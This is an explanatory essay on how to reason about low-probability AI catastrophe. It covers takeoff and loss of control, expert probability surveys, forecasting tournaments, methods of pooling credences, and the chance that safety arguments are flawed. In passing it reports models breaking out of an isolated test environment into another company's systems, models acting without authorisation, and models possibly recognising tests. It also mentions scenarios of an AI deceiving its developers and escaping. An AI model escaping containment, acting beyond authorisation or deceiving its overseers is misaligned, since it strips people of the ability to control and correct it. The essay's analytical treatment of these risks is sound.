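# Low-probability catastrophic failures and decisions about building advanced AI

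## The decision and the ideas it requires

A low-probability catastrophic failure is an unlikely outcome that would do so much damage that even a small chance of it matters when deciding whether to go ahead. Designers of dams, aircraft and nuclear reactors have long had to decide how small a chance is small enough. In artificial intelligence, the failure considered here is an uncontrolled, rapid takeoff, in which AI systems take over the work of AI research, go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years, and people can no longer correct or stop them. Someone who considers this unlikely still has to decide whether to build the systems that might cause it. "Catastrophe" here means human extinction or an irreversible loss of control, and "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work.

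The question reached the general public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Alignment science is the study of how to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Hubinger put the chance of that outcome above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The alarm was about future systems, and Hubinger judged current models low-risk, according to *AISN #81*, an issue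 of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Six days after the resignation, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with the president by telephone that the alarm was excessive.

### Three questions in one dispute

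Hubinger puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, and Trump puts it near zero. Even if they agreed on a number, they could still disagree about the question Fortune (2026) asked in response to Coxon's warning, "So what do we do about it?" How likely a catastrophe is, how well founded that estimate is, and what anyone should do given both are separate questions, and people can agree on one while disagreeing on another.

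Coxon, Hubinger and their colleague Samuel Marks hold much the same view of the danger. Coxon left Anthropic and urged others to consider leaving too, while Hubinger and Marks stayed. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), Coxon says Anthropic's staff reason that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so they had better build advanced AI first. Coxon rejects this argument. In the same week Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, returned to the industry for nearly the same reason that Coxon left it, joining OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

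People who disagree about the probability of extinction can also work on the same project. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026, gave up mathematical research because of worry about extinction and founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Timothy Gowers, an earlier Fields medallist, agreed to advise it without sharing that degree of worry. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers explains that not knowing how worried to be was the reason for joining, and that with stakes this high, Gowers wants as many people as possible to think about the matter.

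An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The basic argument for AI safety*, turns this sort of agreement into a principle. It argues that if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade people will develop a technology they cannot be confident of surviving, the risk is credible enough to warrant urgent investigation and investment in precautions. The 1% is the chance that such a technology is developed, which is a weaker claim than a 1% chance of extinction. Someone whose estimate is 1% and someone whose estimate is 30% can therefore both support research and precautions. It is much less clear that both could support a halt, because a halt requires giving up more, so the difference between their estimates starts to matter again.

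The decision depends on how well founded an estimate is, as well as on the estimate itself. Suppose two engineers each put the chance of failure at 1%. The first relies on a long operating record and would barely change the estimate after another test. The second relies on an argument on paper and would raise the estimate to 20% if one test went badly. Waiting for the test may be worthwhile for the second engineer but probably isn't for the first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives both an estimate and reasons to doubt it. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company's checks have missed is "very unlikely" in the models covered, then lists ways the argument might fail: the models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and models might recognise tests more often than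 the company thinks. A reader could accept "very unlikely" as a fair reading of the evidence and still think the evidence is limited.

### Takeoff and loss of control

Rapid takeoff would be a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years, driven by AI doing AI research. Each generation of systems would help design and train the next, which would do the same work faster. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Parts of it already exist. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code that went into its codebase, though code is only one part of research. It is uncertain whether the loop will speed up enough to produce a jump. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its present rate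 or, if AI began to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically.

Loss of control means a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that hold decisive power. A security breach, even an alarming one, falls short of that. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People lost control of those particular systems only temporarily, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and OpenAI shut down the research prototype involved.

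AI abilities could grow very fast without people losing the power to halt the process, if the systems at each step pursue what their developers intend or if safeguards contain them. (How those people would then use the systems is a separate concern.) However, a faster takeoff leaves less time to check each system. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, treats recursive self-improvement and misalignment as two risks whose interaction troubles researchers most. A misaligned system may be only a nuisance if people have a year to study it, but it may be too late to correct the problem once the system has designed its successor's successor.

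Loss of control does not require a takeoff either. Over fifteen or twenty years of steady progress, firms, armies and governments could hand one function after another to AI systems, each time for good reasons, until nobody could switch the systems off without disabling whatever depends on them. Control could also be lost quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. Such a swarm would not have to be far superhuman or come from an intelligence explosion, though its takeover of the internet would count as loss of control in the sense used here only if people could not regain control of it. A convincing case that takeoff will be slow therefore rules out one path to catastrophe, but not these others.

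### Probability, value and time

How much it leaves standing is a matter of *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given that another is true. Write T for rapid takeoff and L for loss of control. Then

P(L) = P(T) × P(L given T) + P(not T) × P(L given not T).

Suppose, for illustration, that takeoff has a 10% chance of happening, and that the chance of losing control is 50% with takeoff and 5% with slower progress. The total probability of losing control is then 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 9.5%, and nearly half of it comes from cases without takeoff.

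Much of the public argument confuses conditional claims about catastrophe with unconditional ones. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Christiano expects that *if* people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it. *The Problem*, a statement of the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise says that an unprecedented catastrophe will follow if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* objects that today's language models lack abilities that general intelligence would need, such as learning to plan. This is a reason to doubt that the condition will be met. Someone could accept it, put the chance of catastrophe this decade at 1%, and still agree with MIRI about what would happen if such AI were built. The low overall figure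 should not reassure a company that is about to build it, because the company is proposing to make the condition true.

All these numbers are *credences*: probabilities that express how strongly someone believes a claim. A *frequency* is calculated by counting past events. If a type of rocket has failed on 3 of 1,000 launches, its failure frequency is 0.3%, and anyone who checks the records will get the same answer. There are no such records for superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field who gives credences himself, says that people who do so are "just giving you their gut feeling" (quoted in Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). A credence of 10% still has a definite meaning, since whoever holds it should regard odds of nine to one against as fair. But nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, which is one reason such numbers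 are hard to keep in check. Credences and frequencies are easily confused. Axios observes that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while the public hears it as it would hear a 10% chance that an aircraft will crash.

The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project gains 100 units if it works and loses 5,000 if it fails, while not starting it gains and loses nothing. At a 1% chance of failure, its expected value is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 49, so going ahead looks right. Someone who accepts the same 1% but puts the loss at 20,000 gets −101 and decides against it. This is the simplest way two people can agree on a probability but disagree about what to do. In a similar calculation for the safety institute, Gowers finds that if mathematicians can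 cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. Most of the dispute is over the 0.1% estimate.

A harm is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it with any amount of money or effort. If an attempt has a 10% chance of failure and can be repeated once, the chance of failing both times is only 1%, provided the attempts are independent. If the first failure makes a second attempt impossible, the chance stays at 10%. Trial and error, the ordinary way of making technology safe, relies on being able to try again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* therefore argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats. Pausing AI development could also have irreversible effects, because a country that pauses may never recover its lead, even after the pause ends. Those who favor continuing count that as a permanent loss too.

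The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of *h* per month, the chance of catastrophe within *n* months is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A hazard rate of 1% a month gives a chance of about 11% over a year and about 70% over ten years. Conversely, a 10% chance over a decade corresponds to a constant hazard rate of roughly 1% a year.

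The hazard can change from year to year. If it were 0.1% a year for five years and 2% a year for the next five, the total would again be about 10%, with almost all of the risk in the second half. So Hubinger can call current models low-risk and put the ten-year figure above 10% without contradiction.

### Who decides, and what they can choose

Four courses are open in principle. To *proceed* is to keep building as fast as money and technology allow. To *slow down* is to keep building but deliberately leave more time between one level of capability and the next, so that testing and safeguards can catch up. To *pause* is to stop a stated kind of work until some condition holds. To *abandon* is to give up on building superintelligence altogether. In practice, developers combine these courses. In the summer of 2026, Nolan reports, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they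 investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. On 28 August, OpenAI began to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

No single body makes the choice. An option's effect depends on who takes it, because each party compares its choice with a different alternative. Imagine that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer stays in the lead and 12% if it drops out and a careless rival takes over. For the careful developer, staying lowers the risk by two percentage points. A group of states able to stop every developer at once would compare 10% with something much lower, though perhaps not zero. Both could be using the same estimates. The main disagreement between Coxon and the colleagues who stayed is close to this one, and it depends on whether the two-point difference is real or is merely what every competitor in a race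 believes about itself.

**Developers** decide what to train, what to release and when, and they answer to investors. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei said he wanted the whole industry to slow down. A firm that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals, so staff at several companies have asked for government help in building the means to pace development. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion. The day before, critics had issued a statement on the risks the company was taking, and it has since gathered over 1,000 signatures, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

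**Regulators** can set conditions, delay a release or forbid it, usually based on evidence that developers supply. Bengio and colleagues say regulators face an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Regulators can still act abruptly, as in 2026, when Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls.

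**States** can bind every developer on their own territory but none abroad. Partly for this reason, Trump opposes restraint. He argues that if the United States limits AI, China may overtake it. This argument does not depend on the hoax claim, and someone could accept it while fully believing Hubinger's claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also starts from this rivalry, but he holds that competitive pressure cannot justify recklessness and asks the government to help with international coordination. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, under which at least one country would abandon it.

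**Individual researchers** cannot halt anything by themselves. They can stay, leave, speak out or move to safety work, and they bear the losses personally. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). About ten weeks later, the company sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

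## What published probabilities of AI catastrophe mean

Many people in this dispute have estimated the chance of catastrophe, and their estimates vary widely. Scribner collected several in September 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Amodei has said 10% to 25%, Elon Musk about 20% and Hinton 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no figure but considers catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

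People who give a probability of AI catastrophe, or *p(doom)*, can mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or losing control over society, and they often leave out the date and the conditions. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, is more explicit in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Irving gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI, and expects human actions over the next two to ten years to decide whether that happens. Irving does not claim the estimate is precise. It reflects several basic disputes about AI that Irving thinks will remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, so a good answer to one of them could change the estimate substantially.

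### What the surveys asked

In a survey, at least, everyone answers the same question. The best-known one comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In 2023 it asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question has no end date and combines two outcomes, so a researcher who expects people to hand power to machines over several centuries, without anyone being killed, should give a high answer.

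Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The survey's 5% estimate could be accurate even if that complaint is right. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underrated its robustness because they misunderstood its method. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 of their peers "What worries you most about AI?" and concluded that AI researchers are not especially concerned about an existential threat, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two results can both be true because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who puts extinction at 5% may still worry more about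 fraud or surveillance, which they consider nearly certain.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports higher probabilities over a much shorter period. The study surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, read each other's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, assuming firms and governments carry on as they are. The figure was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that covers misuse and accidents as well as misalignment.

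"Catastrophic" here includes outcomes far short of extinction or loss of control, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina, which did over $100 billion of damage in 2005, would meet the financial test. When the experts assumed that people would take pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10%. One was environmental harm and another was inequality and unemployment, neither of which requires anyone to lose control of an AI system. Readers can't add the 24 figures together because the categories overlap. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, could fall under two of them. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures are averages of expert belief, and that small changes to the definitions could push individual risks across the 10% line.

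*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in November 2026, reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result doesn't translate into a probability of catastrophe, because a researcher could favour slowing down whether they put the probability at 1% or 50%, depending on how harmful they think a delay would be.

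### Harm, horizon and condition

How much does the wording matter? The best evidence comes from a single panel that answered several versions of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey carried out in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%. The panel also considered a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. For that, the experts gave separate answers for a world of slow progress, where AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Their medians were:

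| AI progress up to 2030 | Disaster by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the estimated probability is ten times higher for 2100 than for 2030. Estimates for rapid progress are five times those for slow progress at the later dates, and more than twelve times for 2030. The highest estimate is 125 times the lowest, though all come from the same panel and concern the same harm. The choice of harm matters at least as much. For 2050, the estimate is 62% for the smaller event, compared with 1% (slow progress) or 5% (rapid progress) for the larger one.

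The experts' estimates were conditional on rapid progress, which need not involve superintelligence or a takeoff. Estimates that assume a takeoff are far higher. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast to develop AI, cites a 75% probability of catastrophe, defined as irreversible loss of human control, if a takeoff proceeds at full speed. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Someone who accepts it but gives such a takeoff only a 10% chance, and sees a 1% chance of catastrophe without one, has an overall probability of 8.4% and could truthfully quote either 75% or 8.4%.

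Estimates also depend on how forecasters expect people to respond to the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the same 75% for developers who race, and in its model the probability falls to 5.8% if they all follow a common rule. If the starting figure is 25%, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Some of the experts in the 2026 panel likewise doubted that a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller warning events to trigger protective rules first. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but an estimate that is low because the forecaster expects governments to intervene can't be used as a reason for them not to.

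Differences in wording explain only part of the spread in these estimates. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Even assuming rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 5% chance that an event kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's estimate is higher even though it covers a less likely event and a shorter period, so Hubinger and the median expert evidently disagree about AI itself.

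### Whether good forecasters know better

One way to settle a disagreement like this is to trust whoever has forecast best so far. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was held from June to October 2022 to test whether this works. Its 169 participants were specialists in various dangers and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups differed most on AI, with the median specialist giving about a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

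Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a grave threat. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

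The format of the question may matter even more. In a companion survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. A drop of that size would turn 5% into one in 20 million. An employee of the institute thought the effect on the tournament's participants was probably smaller, since many experts had settled views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But nobody measured the effect in either group, and even an effect a hundredth as large would be much larger than the disagreement between them.

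By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Over all the scored questions, which included energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also reports that accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. These results give superforecasters a reason to raise a 0.38% estimate if it rested on slow AI progress, but much less reason if it rested on people keeping control of very capable machines.

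### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. They considered the ways a probability can be well founded and concluded that none is available in this case.

Measuring a frequency requires a group of comparable cases, called a *reference class*, and extinction by AI has none. One could count species that more capable species wiped out, or new technologies that people feared at first, but these give very different answers, and nobody can show which comparison is right. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a kind of asteroid strike that no human has witnessed because they have a well-tested theory of how asteroids move and a count of how many there are. By contrast, researchers have no accepted theory of how AI systems would escape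 control.

That leaves personal judgement, which people can trust when the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can score forecasts of a unique event, and that skill at everyday forecasts may not carry over to very rare ones. A small calculation supports them. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of the disasters happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1. Forecasts of human extinction can't build up even that much evidence, because extinction can happen at most once and would leave nobody to score them.

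They also argue on political grounds that a state owes people reasons they can examine when it limits their freedom, and that a probability no one can derive is not such a reason.

The arguments that these probabilities are unreliable seem to me too strong to dismiss on any of these points, and the tournament's results have since added to them.

A claim that the risk of AI catastrophe is below one in a thousand is no better supported by a reference class or theory than a claim that it is 50%.

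Defenders of stated credences reply that the decision depends on a probability even when nobody states one. The project described earlier, which gains 100 units if it works and loses 5,000 if it fails, has a positive expected value only if the chance of failure is below about 2%. A government that weighs outcomes this way and allows the project is acting as if the chance were under 2%, even if no official has said so, and one that forbids it is acting as if the chance were higher. Stating the number lets other people challenge it. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security practitioners from the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% of respondents judged the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe to be at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

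The reply shows that a decision can imply a probability, but this does not make the probability more accurate. An observer often can't infer the probability from the decision, because a government that goes ahead may believe the risk is tiny or may care less about the loss. Some decision rules also use a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

The dispute therefore matters more for some policies than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would help even if the risk were negligible, so adopting them doesn't require agreement on a probability. A long halt to development has greater drawbacks, so deciding for or against one requires some view of how likely catastrophe is. Irving accepts that the uncertainty will remain and calls for a pause anyway.

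### Building estimates from scenarios

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to improve probability estimates by first imagining what could happen, because nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on the historical record counts only the first group, and so tends to underestimate the risk from a new technology.

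Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise that the US government sets for insurers. One version describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, a stated quantity of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest. No such attack has occurred, but this much detail lets insurers estimate what they would have to pay. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write similarly detailed scenarios, that insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, and that decision-makers combine the results. The teams would then repeat the process so that fewer possible events remain unimagined.

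In the simplest model, events of a given kind occur at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss Z. The expected loss over *t* years is λ × *t* × the average of Z. If underwriters estimate that a certain kind of AI-enabled attack on a power grid occurs at an average rate of one per 200 years and causes an average loss of $40 billion, the expected loss over a decade is $2 billion. The chance of at least one such attack over that decade is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9%.

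It is important for different people to write the scenarios and estimate their probabilities, because added detail makes a story more convincing even though it can only make it less probable. Someone who has spent weeks making a scenario plausible is badly placed to judge how likely it is. The detail is still useful because it shows which steps would all have to succeed and where a safeguard might stop them.

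The method probably suits large but survivable harms best. An underwriter who prices the Atlanta bomb knows a lot about explosives, radiation and the value of offices. The underwriter has to guess the chance of each step in a scenario where an AI system deceives its developers and escapes, so the method replaces one large guess with several smaller ones. The simple model also assumes that events can recur, which extinction can't. Carpenter and colleagues accept that some ambiguity will always remain, because a list of scenarios never includes the ones nobody thought of.

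### Combining credences that disagree

Anyone who wants a single probability of catastrophe has to combine the existing estimates. The result depends heavily on the method, as it would for three advisers whose credences are 0.1%, 5% and 50%.

The arithmetic mean of the three advisers' probabilities is (0.1 + 5 + 50) / 3, or 18.4%. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is 2.9%. The geometric mean of the chances of *no* catastrophe is 78%, so the two results add up to only 81% rather than 100%. To avoid this, statisticians often take the geometric mean of the *odds*, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The advisers' odds are about 0.001, 0.053 and 1. Their geometric mean is 0.037, which corresponds to a probability of 3.6%, about a fifth of the arithmetic mean.

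The arithmetic mean is the right way to combine the three advisers' estimates if exactly one of them is correct and each is equally likely to be. The most worried adviser's estimate of 50% contributes almost 17 percentage points to the mean, however low the other two estimates are, so it largely determines the result. Lowering the least worried adviser's estimate from 0.1% to 0.0001% would hardly change the mean.

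Taking the geometric mean of the odds assumes that each credence measures the same quantity, with an error as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. Usefully, if all three advisers learn the same fact and adjust their odds by the same factor, the pooled odds change by that factor too. But one extremely low credence can greatly reduce the result. The same change from 0.1% to 0.0001% would cut the pooled probability from 3.6% to about 0.4%, and a single credence of exactly zero would bring it to zero. Some researchers answered 0% in the 2023 survey, so an analyst would have to alter or drop their answers before using this method.

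The choice can reverse a decision. If a project gains 100 units when it works and loses 1,000 when it fails, its expected value is about −102 at a failure probability of 18.4% and about +60 at 3.6%. The same problem is less visible in published surveys. The 5% and the 16.2% from the 2023 survey are the median and the arithmetic mean of the same answers. The Delphi figures are means and the 2026 panel's are medians, so part of the difference between the two studies may come from using different statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the tournament's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it could only check this on short-term questions.

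Averaging probabilities helps little if the people who gave them copied one another. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among the researchers. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations. The models' agreement plausibly reflects what people had already written. If so, their answers add almost nothing to the human estimates they came from.

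## The chance that a safety argument is mistaken

Some estimates of catastrophic risk come from calculations instead of surveys. In 1999, three physicists calculated that a new particle collider had at most a one in 500 million chance per year of destroying the Earth. The chance that such a calculation contains a mistake is usually far greater than one in 500 million, even though the result looks much firmer than a forecaster's gut feeling.

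Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how much this possibility should change the estimate. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the report's argument being sound. A report gives P(X given A), because its authors cannot fully allow for a flaw in their own reasoning. Someone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), which is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

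This is the same rule that split the risk of losing control into cases with and without a takeoff.

Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose a reader finds the argument very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway adds just under one in a billion. The reader's estimate is therefore about a thousand times the report's, and if the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the report. The same correction applies to a report that a catastrophe is impossible, since it shows only that if everything its authors believe is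 true, the catastrophe can't happen.

Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to examine whether a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is realistic. The raw rate in biomedicine was about 6 in 100,000, but under one statistical model it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal had received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals also leave many flawed papers unretracted, so the true error rate is higher. But many errors don't undermine a paper's conclusion, and it makes sense to call an argument unsound only if its flaw would. A looser definition raises P(not A) but lowers P(X given not A), and only their product matters.

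The correction matters mainly for very small estimates. An extra risk of 0.001% doubles an estimate of 0.001%, but it only raises an estimate of 10% to 10.001%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would hardly change, but anyone who calls the risk negligible has to show that their argument is extremely reliable.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts that can fail separately. The *theory* is the general background science, the *model* applies it to the specific case, and the *calculation* produces a number from the model.

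Lord Kelvin estimated from the planet's temperature and the way heat flows through rock that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. The estimate was wrong because Kelvin's theory left out the extra heat supplied by radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed this problem.

Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test on 1 March 1954, went wrong because of a faulty model. Its designers at Los Alamos were leading physicists who knew how dangerous the experiment was. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics involved, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

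The calculation can be wrong even when the theory and model are adequate. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

If mistakes in calculation are independent of the other two kinds, the chance that the whole argument holds is

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

With illustrative values of 99.9%, 99% and 99%, P(A) is 97.9%, so an argument whose parts all look reliable still has about a 2% chance of failing. Some evidence is available for the last of these values. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know lives are at stake. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts do better and suggest one error per thousand simple calculations. Software errors can last longer. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language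 went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. A model of a catastrophe also has to work under conditions that nobody has tried.

### The collider reports

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions might create a *strangelet*, a speck of hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert the nuclei around it into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. The laboratory asked four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, to review the danger. The revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, lists four conditions for such a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, collisions would have to produce them, and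 the lumps would have to carry negative charge, since positive ones repel nuclei. The physicists considered each condition unlikely.

They also had an argument that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If such collisions were dangerous, astronomers should see the damage. The argument is most impressive for *vacuum decay*, a feared change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth by now, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay.

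Strangelets were harder to rule out this way. About 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on the Moon's surface without destroying it. However, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in this argument. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up, whereas RHIC's beams collide head-on and could leave one almost at rest.

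Dar and colleagues therefore looked for head-on collisions in nature. They estimated how many cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, how often two of these collide in space at similar energies, and how many slow strangelets would result. The strangelets would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas formed new stars, which the strangelets would then blow up. Dar and colleagues derived their limit of one in 500 million per year from the number of stars that explode, which astronomers know roughly.

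Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument. If even one step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, that chance would be far larger than the limit the argument was meant to establish. If every step did, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the limit.

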